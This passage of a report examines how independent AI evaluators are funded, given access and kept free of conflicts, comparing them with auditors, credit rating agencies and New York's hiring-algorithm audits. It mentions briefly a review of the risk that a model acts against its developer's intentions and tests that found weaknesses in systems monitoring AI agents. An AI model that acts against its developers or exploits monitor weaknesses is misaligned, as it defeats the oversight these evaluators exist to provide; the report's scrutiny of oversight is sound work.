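A few days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named METR as an example of an evaluator that could have continuing, "employee-like" access. These evaluators would report incidents, check whether a company kept its safety commitments, and help assess both finished models and their training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

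Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

That is a real change from the earlier terms. METR staff had reviewed another part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions in important settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or stop its publication. It did neither, and its comments led only to minor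 changes. Still, when a company can suppress a review, readers have to wonder whether it has suppressed others, and they have less reason to wonder this about METR's later reports.

Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. They have less access and more limited publishing rights than METR. Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The letter's bar on "other significant commercial business" matters more for a firm like Accenture, which advises companies on adopting AI, than for a small nonprofit.

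In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | What the developer can hold back |
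|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review, on Anthropic's earlier terms | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto it | Any part |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Employee-like | No veto | Narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights than METR's | Depends on the evaluator's terms |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | Independent | Confidential information, and OpenAI can request a delay |

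The word "narrow" can be interpreted in many ways. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its November assessment, to avoid helping other developers. Under the Forum's letter, this removal might count as protecting intellectual property, or even public safety. A redaction can therefore meet the letter's conditions and still prevent outsiders from checking the conclusion.

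The scope of an evaluation can matter as much as redaction, but it gets less attention. Evaluators have at least seen the material that is redacted, but they may never learn what they would have found on a subject the agreement leaves out. A developer can also narrow the scope later, as Anthropic did when it dropped METR's planned check on how the company divided its computing power.

Access does not determine how an evaluator should use it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes that point in its title, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Six people with staff badges can read far more of Anthropic's documents than METR could in the spring, but two such teams could read the same documents and still disagree about whether the company had crossed its threshold.

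### The White House accord

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 "pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's one-sentence summary.

Each part of that sentence is open to interpretation. "Independent" could mean only that the evaluator owns no shares in the company, or everything in the Forum's letter. "Partner" could mean giving outsiders desks and internal accounts for a year, or commissioning a single report. "Auditors or evaluators" covers two different jobs. An information-security auditor checks a company against existing control objectives, while an evaluator of catastrophic risk may have to invent the test. A company could keep the promise, as Anthropic summarises it, by hiring only information-security auditors. The summary also includes no minimum access, duty to publish or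 criteria.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune commentary, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and raises the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Avani Desai runs Schellman, which, as the article discloses, sells accredited AI assurance. The firm would probably gain business if companies had to choose accredited assessors. The question is still fair. An accreditation body can check an assessor's training, procedures and conflicts of interest, but it would need agreed criteria to check whether the assessor reached the right verdict on a dangerous model.

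### Gaps in AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first post in late November, people involved with the Forum replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then read it and published a list of loopholes on 3 December. The standard is 19 pages long, while the policy that many medical journals share is about one page. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references are specific to AI, and Bak-Coleman complains that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

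Bak-Coleman describes an invented case and says that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of it. Andy and his sister found an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. He also worries that a harsh report would mean no more invitations. He writes a favourable report and takes the job.

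That criticism of the checklist is fair, but it is too harsh on the standard as a whole. AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, and a job offer from the company under evaluation is plainly one. The accountants' Code also backs up its specific rules with general duties. A general duty is weaker in practice, though, because someone with a job offer can persuade themselves that it isn't relevant, whereas a direct question would force them to disclose it or lie.

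**Recent jobs and job talks.** The checklist question on employment covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation. Scientific journals usually look back further. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three real examples, all from evaluators that adopted AEF-1 early.

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. METR's checklist for that report does not mention his earlier job. The relevant question covers only simultaneous work, so METR could truthfully answer "no". The post that Bak-Coleman cites for the move dates from September 2025, eight months before the report, so a 48-month rule would have covered the OpenAI job.

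Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI might manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists Hewitt as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o and other models behave in conversations about mental health. An accountant would look for a financial threat and a self-review threat, which arises when people evaluate their own earlier work. The self-review threat would be serious if the Transluce report had relied on or judged the persuasion work. It looks modest because the subjects differ, but readers can judge that only if they know about both jobs. Transluce's recusal rule would not have applied, because it covers people who currently work for a developer, but Transluce staff must also report potential conflicts more generally.

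The third example is the most troubling. One member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the November assessment, while the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was again "no". METR deserves some credit for reporting the talks in its own disclosures section, which is Bak-Coleman's source, because the checklist did not require it. But by METR's own test, a reasonable outsider would probably have less trust in an assessor who might soon work for the company. Unlike a belief or a friendship, this conflict is easy to remedy by taking the person off the work, although such a small team would have noticed the loss.

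**Competitors' stakes.** AEF-1's rule on control covers only the developer under evaluation, so it does not stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse. A rival's shares must be disclosed, however. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with how the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

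In a current example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor 19 months later. If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire has an investor that could benefit from bad news about OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI presumably knew about the investment when it chose Goodfire, since it had been publicly announced. The Forum's later letter would rule out Goodfire if Anthropic owned or governed it, but perhaps not if Anthropic has only a small stake.

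**Future access.** A standard for conduct during one evaluation can do little about an evaluator's hopes of getting the next one. The Forum's letter deals with this better than AEF-1 because its ban on retaliation is directed at the companies. The ban would be easier to enforce if agreements ran for a fixed period and companies could end them early only for stated reasons. Otherwise, a company can nearly always describe a refusal to renew as an ordinary change of priorities.

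Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's policy shows how much an evaluator can disclose and how easily a definition can leave something out. In 2025, Transluce received 38% of its revenue from AI developers' employees (32% from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees), all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. It received nothing from the companies themselves.

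This complicates Transluce's work at OpenAI. In 2025 Transluce received more than five times as much in donations from the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, as from OpenAI's own staff. Those donors cannot edit its reports, and they may have given because they want honest evaluation. But if much of their wealth is in Anthropic shares, their future donations may depend on how well Anthropic does. Transluce promises to disclose funding from a developer's competitors and their employees alongside its findings.

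But its definition of "developer employee" covers only people who worked for a developer when they gave the money. Someone who left Anthropic last month and kept all their shares isn't covered, and neither is a wealthy early investor who never worked there. An evaluator could close this gap by asking large donors whether they have significant holdings in any frontier developer, whatever their job.

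### Shared money and shared beliefs

A broader complaint is that many evaluators belong to one network, effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Curi (2026) reported for Axios, in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to the movement.

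Bak-Coleman describes a triangle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum, and previously worked for OpenAI, a university research centre, a philanthropic adviser and a forecasting institute. Bak-Coleman links the last three to effective altruism. He compares the arrangement to a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying for inspectors of BP and Shell, whom few people would call independent.

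Gyges (2026) makes the most detailed version of this criticism against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a polemic subtitled "No." METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic. The funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

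Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. On its *Updates* page, METR reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If the $10 million was part of that, it was about a seventh of the total. METR could carry on without it, although the remaining donors may have ties of their own.

Some of the other objections do not depend on tracing money. METR has about 35 employees, so the six at Anthropic, which employs thousands, are roughly a sixth of METR's staff. A bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges also objects that METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which could be worth millions of dollars. Free use for testing resembles an auditor's access to the books, since an evaluator has to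 run a model to test it, but free use for METR's other research is closer to a gift.

METR has mostly responded with disclosure. Gyges quotes its statement that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Transluce relies on publishing its sources of income and denying funders any editorial control. These answers are honest and give critics much of their material, but disclosing a friendship doesn't make it easier to criticise the friend. The accountants' Code would treat such a friendship as a familiarity threat and call for someone else to do or review the work.

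METR's published work is some evidence that the ties have not made it unwilling to criticize AI companies. METR contradicted Anthropic's account of how close the company was to its own threshold. In separate three-week tests, METR staff found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. Bak-Coleman would reply that the argument is about structure and public trust, not any individual's conduct. That is reasonable, since auditors need to appear independent for the same reason.

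It is also unclear which way the alleged bias would run. The oil-company comparison suggests leniency, because the inspectors' money ultimately comes from people who profit from oil. But donors who fear an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming results. METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before could both alarm those donors and please Anthropic's investors, so someone determined to find bias could cite it as evidence of bias in either direction.

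The Forum's letter includes a partial remedy, a demand for several evaluators with differing viewpoints. Its own signatories range from Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of machines escaping human control, to Joy Buolamwini, who is known for exposing bias in facial-recognition software. If a developer embedded people from both traditions, they would be less likely to share a blind spot. But the letter sets no minimum number of evaluators, and a company could choose four organisations with the same donors.

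Gyges suggests, more practically, that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be fairly ordinary work for an accountant, because rules on shareholdings, family ties and outside jobs already exist, and two firms applying them to METR's staff would probably reach similar answers. An accounting firm could therefore assess METR's independence from Anthropic long before anyone could judge METR's findings about Anthropic's models by an accepted standard.

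### What the rules protect

| Rules | The evaluator's interests | The conduct of the work | The choice of measure and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 on control and conflicts | No control by the developer; a published conflict policy; disclosure of conflicts | A checklist for each evaluation | None |
| The Forum's letter | No ownership by frontier companies; no other significant business; no reward that depends on findings; secure funding | Editorial control; access like that of senior staff; several evaluators; limited redaction | Openness about methods; no retaliation for choosing "reasonable" ones |
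| Transluce's policy | No staff with a job or large stake at the developer; no equity in developers; disclosure of income | No editorial control by funders | No funding that puts areas of research off limits |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms | Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the developer and not to depend on it | Access to internal information; independent publication, subject to redaction | At OpenAI, a scope agreed with each assessor |
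| The White House accord, as Anthropic summarises it | Auditors or evaluators must be "independent" | Companies must work with them | None |

Only four entries fall in the third column, and none concerns a threshold. Two protect an evaluator's freedom to choose what to study and how, and one lets readers see that choice afterwards. The fourth, the agreed scope at OpenAI, can restrict the choice because OpenAI has a say in what the assessor examines.

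The letter's protection for "reasonable" methods comes closest to a rule about measures. But two assessors could both use reasonable methods and comply with every rule in the table, yet reach opposite verdicts on the same model because they set different spending limits for a test like AISI's Zero Energy.

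## How have other professions managed assessors who set their own standards?

In the 1920s, two honest American auditors could also have reached opposite verdicts on the same company, because nobody had settled which accounting methods were acceptable and each would have relied on personal judgement. Their professional body wrote the accounting rules itself from 1938 until 1973, when a separate board took over.

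Other assessors still set their own standards. Public audit offices set the criteria for their audits of government programmes, under a public mandate. Credit rating agencies write their own methods for grading debt, and the borrowers who issue the debt usually pay the agencies.

### American auditing before accepted principles

Until 1934, no federal body regulated what American companies told their shareholders. State laws rarely required audited accounts, and companies used several different methods for the same kind of transaction, as Zeff (2021) recounts in *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting*. George O. May, the senior partner of Price, Waterhouse & Co., feared that the government would take over accounting and tried to pre-empt it. After the stock market crash of 1929, the New York Stock Exchange agreed to work with the American Institute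 of Accountants, the auditors' professional body. (It later became the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and "the Institute" below means either.) The Institute formed a committee of senior partners from the six largest audit firms, chaired by May.

In September 1932 the committee sent the Exchange a 15-page letter proposing five broad principles, some of them aimed at abuses of the 1920s. Beyond those, May wanted companies to choose their own methods, provided they disclosed those methods to shareholders and kept to them. The Exchange never adopted that scheme, but one phrase survived in its approved form of audit certificate. From January 1934, the certificate stated that the accounts "fairly present, in accordance with accepted principles of accounting" the company's position and results. Auditors were now vouching that companies followed accepted principles, although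 the committee had named only five.

In the first half of 1935, more than 2,500 listed companies had to register with the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and anyone could buy copies of the filings for ten cents a page. Carman Blough, the SEC's first chief accountant and later the Institute's director of research, recalled in *Development of Accounting Principles in the United States* (1967) that people could see for the first time how widely the accounting methods of well-known companies differed.

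Two of the SEC's commissioners, both lawyers, wanted the SEC to write the accounting rules. Its chief accountant disagreed, but in autumn 1937 he warned the Institute's members that the SEC would reduce the differences in accounting practice if they did not. In April 1938 the SEC announced a compromise: it would presume that accounts were misleading if their accounting principles lacked "substantial authoritative support", even if the notes disclosed what the company had done. The SEC kept the right to decide what counted as support, but the profession could supply that support.

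*A “New Deal” for the profession* (Detzen, 2018) reports that auditors saw their expertise as a matter of professional judgement and personal integrity, and agreed to codify it in rules only under pressure from the SEC and academics.

### Rules written by audit firms

Several large audit firms began meeting to agree on common principles. They had so many SEC-registered clients that whatever they agreed on would probably count as having authoritative support. They then decided that an official committee of the Institute would carry more weight, and each firm paid an equal share of the committee's costs for the first few years. The Committee on Accounting Procedure began work in late 1938 with 21 members.

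The committee's members first considered writing a comprehensive statement of principles. They thought this might take five years and the SEC might not wait that long, so they dealt with the most pressing disputes one at a time. Over 20 years the committee issued 51 bulletins and gradually eliminated some questionable practices. But it made no firm choice between "acceptable" alternatives, and it did not try to ban widely used methods, even those that conflicted with its own recommendations. This account comes from *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards* (Wheat, Biegler and colleagues, 1972), the report of a study group that the Institute later appointed. By the late 1950s critics, many of them accountants, complained that investors could not compare one company's accounts with another's. The committee had also failed to agree on the hardest problems, such as how to account for changing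 prices (Zeff, 2001, *Work of the Special Committee on Research Program*).

In 1959 the Institute replaced the committee with an Accounting Principles Board. Its founders hoped that research would produce a few basic postulates, from which the board could derive principles and then detailed rules. The board rejected the first two major studies as too radical for the time. Only 11 of the 24 studies it authorised up to 1967 had appeared by the end of 1971. From 1964, under pressure from the SEC to act, the board returned to the committee's practice of settling problems one by one.

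Its worst defeat came over a tax credit that Congress gave companies in 1962 for buying new equipment. Suppose a company would otherwise report a profit of $200,000 a year, and it gets a $70,000 credit on a machine that will last ten years. Its first-year profit is $270,000 if it counts the whole credit at once, but $207,000 if it spreads the credit evenly over the machine's life. The first figure is about 30% higher, although the company has the same machine and the same cash either way.

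The board chose to spread the credit. Four of the eight members from the largest audit firms dissented, and three of them announced that their firms would not follow the rule, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*. Companies and government officials protested that the rule would weaken the incentive to invest. In January 1963, a month after the board issued the rule, the SEC said it would accept either method. The following year, the board gave in. Leonard Spacek, a board member, objected that it was approving "accounting of the type that precipitated the 1929 financial crisis". The board tried again in 1967 and 1971, but Congress then passed a law that let companies choose their method.

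This dispute shows that an agreed procedure achieves little without a way to enforce the result. The board had the expertise and enough votes to pass its rule, but three of the firms that were supposed to apply it refused, and the regulator did not make them.

### Why the Institute gave up the job

By 1972 the board had 18 members, all of whom had to belong to the Institute. Fourteen were practising auditors, and by tradition each of the eight largest firms had a seat. Most members gave the board between half and two-thirds of their working time while remaining partners in their firms, which kept paying them. Wheat and colleagues put the full cost of the board's work at about $2.8 million a year. About three-quarters of that was time and travel contributed by members' firms.

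Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, chaired the study group, and four of its seven members were neither practising accountants nor members of the Institute. The group did not find that clients had bought votes on the board. It thought this risk was hard to assess, and suspected that members might feel more pressure from their own partners than from clients. Its main concern was that a widespread belief that the board gave in to clients, even a mistaken one, would weaken the board's position. The group saw "no way of avoiding this difficulty except through a full-time board".

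Critics also had practical complaints. They said that part-time members could not respond quickly to urgent problems, and that the Institute's membership rule kept out financial analysts, academics and company finance directors who were not certified accountants. One board member objected to admitting finance directors, comparing it to letting a baseball batter call the balls and strikes. Wheat's group answered that a batter should not umpire but may reasonably have a say in the rules. The group also considered giving the job to a government agency but decided against it, mainly because they feared political pressure, and cited the action Congress had just taken on the tax credit.

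They proposed a Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) on these terms:

- It would have seven full-time, salaried members, who would hold no other business positions during their five-year terms.
- Four members would come from auditing practice, and the other three would not need to be certified accountants.
- A new standard would need five votes and would come with a published history.
- A separate foundation would raise the money and appoint the members.

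The study group chose to remove the rule-writers' conflict of interest instead of managing it with safeguards. But it still gave auditors influence by reserving a majority of seats for former practitioners, because it thought auditors would not enforce standards they regarded as someone else's.

FASB took over in 1973 on largely these terms, as the SEC Historical Society records. That year the Institute's members adopted an ethics rule backing official accounting standards, and the SEC declared its support for the standard-setter for the first time, according to Zeff. FASB's parent body, the Financial Accounting Foundation (1977), stressed that FASB neither regulated auditing nor set auditing standards, the rules for conducting an audit. Different bodies thus began setting American accounting and auditing standards about 40 years after auditors first certified that accounts followed "accepted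 principles".

The change helped mostly with the problem it was meant to solve. Zeff describes a climate of mutual respect between the SEC and FASB, after decades in which the SEC had intervened actively in the work of the earlier bodies. But from the 1990s, companies that disliked a standard increasingly lobbied Congress instead. In 1995 they forced FASB to drop a plan to make companies count employees' stock options as an expense, and FASB did not succeed in requiring this until 2004. A later monograph by Zeff discusses 35 instances of political lobbying over accounting standards since the 1940s, in the United States, in Britain and at the international standard-setters. The new board also did not end auditors' own conflicts of interest. GAO's *Major Issues Progress and Concerns*, a review by the congressional audit office of reforms between 1972 and 1995, still listed auditor independence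 as unresolved.

### New criteria for every audit

Performance auditors examine whether a government programme is economical, efficient and effective, which roughly means whether it buys its resources cheaply, gets the most out of them, and achieves what it was meant to. There is no equivalent of an accounting framework for judging both a prison service and a vaccination campaign, so the auditors generally work out new criteria for each audit. They usually do the measuring too, in what is called a direct engagement.

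The *Performance Audit Standard* (2019) of INTOSAI, the international body for national audit offices, requires the auditor to establish suitable criteria. Its tests of suitability are nearly the same as those in ISAE 3000. The auditor must discuss the criteria with the audited body but makes the final decision. INTOSAI regards developing criteria as a possible benefit of the audit, since a programme's managers may never have worked out what good performance would be.

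Auditors can take criteria from laws, regulations, professional standards, scientific knowledge, the audited body's own targets, or the best practice of similar organisations. Bias could enter when they choose among these sources. INTOSAI's *Central Concepts for Performance Auditing* (2019) includes identifying the criteria among the decisions that make independence important. It lists the accountants' five threats to independence and adds a sixth, "management participation", which arises when the audited body becomes too involved in the audit. The remedies are much the same as the accountants' safeguards.

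Suppose, for example, that a parliament pays an agency to insulate 100,000 homes in three years to reduce heating bills. To judge whether the programme worked, the auditor divides the question into three parts and finds a criterion for each.

| Question | Criterion | Source of the criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agency reach enough homes? | 100,000 homes in three years | The law that created the programme | 90,000 homes |
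| Was the cost reasonable? | £1,500 per home | Average cost of similar regional schemes | £1,800 per home |
| Did heating bills fall because of it? | A larger fall than in similar homes without insulation | Standard research practice | A 12% fall, against 5% in the other homes |

When the auditor discusses the criteria with the agency's managers, they object that one of the regional schemes covered mainly new houses, which are cheaper to insulate. The auditor checks, agrees and leaves that scheme out, which raises the benchmark to £1,650. The agency's costs are now 9% above it instead of 20%. If the managers had asked the auditor to leave out every scheme cheaper than theirs, the auditor should have refused. INTOSAI's view is that discussing the criteria does not mean the audited body dictates conditions or controls the audit.

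The report would explain where each criterion came from, how the benchmark changed and why the results support the conclusions. It would not contain a formal opinion like the one auditors give on a company's accounts, because INTOSAI considers that impossible in a performance audit.

The auditor in this example doesn't decide whether insulating homes is a good use of public money or whether 100,000 is the right number. Many audit offices have no mandate to question the merits of a policy. The legislature sets the programme's purpose in law, and the auditor decides how to judge whether it succeeded. An AI evaluator who sets a threshold for catastrophic risk has no such law to start from.

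INTOSAI accepts that auditors of complex subjects may find or refine criteria during the audit, whereas some people want AI evaluators to record their plans in advance. Changing the criteria is sensible if auditors discover a better comparison halfway through, but by then they may also know which comparisons would embarrass the agency.

In the United States, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, plays a similar role to INTOSAI's standards. *Chapter 7* of its 2007 edition describes audit objectives as questions that auditors answer by assessing evidence against criteria. GAO is an audit office, so its own auditors follow the rules it writes. It revised the current edition with help from an outside advisory council and after public comment on a draft. Its staff must also attest to their independence every two weeks, according to GAO's *Updating Government Auditing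 Standards*.

A public mandate and public funding protect auditors more than any of these procedures. An audit office usually gets its powers from law and its budget from the state, so the agency under audit cannot hire a milder auditor, withhold a fee or decline to invite the auditors back. The office can often choose its own subjects too. IDI's *Performance Audit Handbook* (2025), written to train audit offices, uses Zambia's audit office as an example of how to look for subjects. This protection is incomplete, because a government that dislikes an audit office can try to cut its budget or appoint a friendlier head.

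It is harder to establish how well all this works, because standards describe what auditors should do and are poor evidence of how often two offices would choose similar criteria for the same programme. Auditors still have a reason to choose carefully, since INTOSAI warns that reports risk losing authority when experts in the field challenge them.

### Credit ratings before the financial crisis

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The agency writes the methodology, applies it and publishes a grade, with AAA the highest. The issuer of the debt usually pays for the rating and wants it to be high, because investors accept lower interest on debt they think is safe.

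Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, rating agencies rated many collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, so the top tranche can be much safer than the average loan in the pool. The rating agency decides how large the top tranche can be and still deserve AAA. For a hypothetical pool of $500 million, a model might support an AAA tranche of 60%, or $300 million. An agency that allowed 70% would let the bank sell another $50 million of debt as AAA.

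Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, looked for this kind of generosity in 916 CDOs by comparing the AAA share implied by a leading agency's main model with the share the agency allowed. The agency frequently allowed more, and its adjustments grew over time. Factors that might have justified the adjustments explained little of them, but the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model got the largest increases. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default-rate standard for AA, the next grade down.

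The CDOs with large adjustments were later downgraded more severely than the others. The agency could have argued that its analysts were correcting for what the model left out, but then those CDOs should have done no worse. The downgrades are strong evidence that the adjustments were mistaken, though not that anyone made them to please a customer.

A companion study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011), bears more directly on motive because it compares two departments of one agency that faced different financial incentives. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored them afterwards. The gap did not come from changes in the assets, long delays between the two departments' reports, or the market's collapse in 2007. CDOs that had received the more favourable assumptions were also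 more likely to be downgraded. If the rating department had followed the monitoring department's procedures, 19.7% of the CDOs would apparently have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the key rating criteria.

Griffin and Tang could detect all this because the agency had a main model whose results they could compare with its ratings across 916 deals. When an assessor has no fixed method, no such comparison is possible. A developer's overall judgement that an AI model is "Critical", or an evaluator's that it is not, would be much harder to audit in this way.

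The issuers could also choose among agencies. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by a single agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, which suggests that some issuers had shopped for the most generous rating. Even if every agency is sincere, an issuer who approaches several and keeps the best offer is in the same position as an evaluator who runs five defensible tests and reports the one that suits the developer.

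Bias does not explain the whole disaster. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), the published version of Benmelech's study, notes that the ratings came from simulations prone to model errors. If the models underestimated how many homeowners would default together, an impartial analyst who followed them exactly would still have given AAA ratings to some very bad debt. More than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 affected securities rated AAA. CDOs built from asset-backed securities, such as those based on home loans, caused 42% of the write-downs at financial institutions worldwide.

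### The wall between methods and sales

Governments responded with new rules for credit rating agencies. In the United States, *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against Credit Rating Agencies* (Zhou and Kumar, 2012) summarises the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as calling for tighter regulation and more disclosure, and seeking to make agencies liable for erroneous ratings. SEC rules adopted in 2014 bar an agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helped to determine it, or to develop or approve the methodology behind it, also takes part in sales or marketing. The ban also covers analysts influenced by sales considerations.

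The European Union's 2009 regulation has similar aims. It bars analysts from negotiating fees with the companies they rate. It also requires each agency to have a review function, independent of the business lines that produce ratings, to check its methodologies and models. The methodologies must be rigorous and systematic, and the agency must validate them against historical experience.

Neither American nor European authorities may dictate what a rating methodology contains, so the agencies still write their own criteria. Issuers still pay most of the bills. The rules separate staff within each agency, whereas American accountants moved their rule-makers into a different organisation. Internal separation is weaker because the staff on both sides work for the same owners and depend on the same sales.

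Its effect is difficult to isolate. By the time the rules arrived, the market for the riskiest CDOs had collapsed, and agencies also faced new disclosure duties, the prospect of lawsuits and much more suspicious investors. If ratings have improved, any of these could be the reason. The study of the two departments is somewhat encouraging, since staff with different incentives made more accurate assumptions before any law required a separation. But the agency seems to have ignored its monitoring department's findings, and separating staff is of little use if nobody has to act on their work.

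### Conditions for trusting an assessor's own criteria

Together, the three histories suggest six conditions under which people have had good reason to trust criteria that assessors wrote themselves. AI evaluators partly meet some of them.

| Condition | Evidence from other professions | AI evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody with a stake in the result pays the people who write the criteria | FASB's members gave up other business positions; rating agencies kept their paying issuers | Partly. METR refuses cash from developers, but some evaluators charge them and all need access |
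| Someone else sets the policy goal | Legislatures do this for performance auditors | Rarely. Developers write most thresholds, and METR wrote its own for GPT-5 |
| The assessed party can object to the criteria but not veto them | INTOSAI requires discussion and gives the auditor the final say | Partly. Evaluators mostly choose their own tests, but developers can limit the scope |
| The assessed party cannot switch to a more lenient assessor | Agencies cannot choose their public auditor; CDO issuers could choose their rater | No. Developers decide whom to invite |
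| An authority stands behind the criteria | The SEC's refusal to back the 1962 tax-credit rule killed it | No. Developers can ignore an evaluator's levels of concern |
| Events show fairly soon whether the criteria were any good | Defaults and downgrades exposed the CDO ratings | For some tests, such as whether an attack on software works, but not for catastrophes |

No single condition was enough. Events eventually exposed rating agencies' bad criteria, for example, but only after investors had lost enormous sums.

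Evaluators can do a lot to change how they are funded and how they consult developers on their tests, but they cannot set their own policy goal or create an authority to enforce it. American accountants did not create theirs either. They began writing rules in earnest because the SEC had the legal power to write the rules itself and had told them it would if they did not.

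## What happened when laws required algorithm audits before criteria were settled?

Unlike the SEC, New York City and the European Union legally required algorithm audits while people were still arguing about the criteria auditors should use.

New York prescribed a calculation but set no passing score. The EU required auditors to judge whether platforms had met their legal duties, but left key terms in those duties undefined. Companies and the auditors they hired had to decide what counted as passing and what the terms meant. In New York, most of the employers who answered researchers' questions said the law did not apply to them.

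### New York's calculation

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in force since July 2023, covers software that uses machine learning to score, rank or select people for jobs and promotions. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and give the required notices.

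The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and of each combination of the two. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 men and 36 women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

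Under a long-standing rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if the employer publishes the figure. The city's lawmakers expected that publishing the figures would let applicants avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would then look for fairer ones.

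### How much did the formula settle?

Auditors had less freedom than evaluators of advanced AI models have, because the law set a formula, but they still had considerable discretion. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors or a standards body to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

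In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The law defines an impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

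Auditors could also choose which data to use. They could pool records from several employers that used the same tool, so an employer might publish ratios that had little to do with its own hiring. If there were too few real records, they could use test data. In one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results could not show how the tool scores real people.

The measure also has a construct validity problem, because employers rarely interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above it. The women's impact ratio is 0.48 / 0.52, or about 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.06 / 0.14, or about 0.43, though the audited ratio would still be 0.92.

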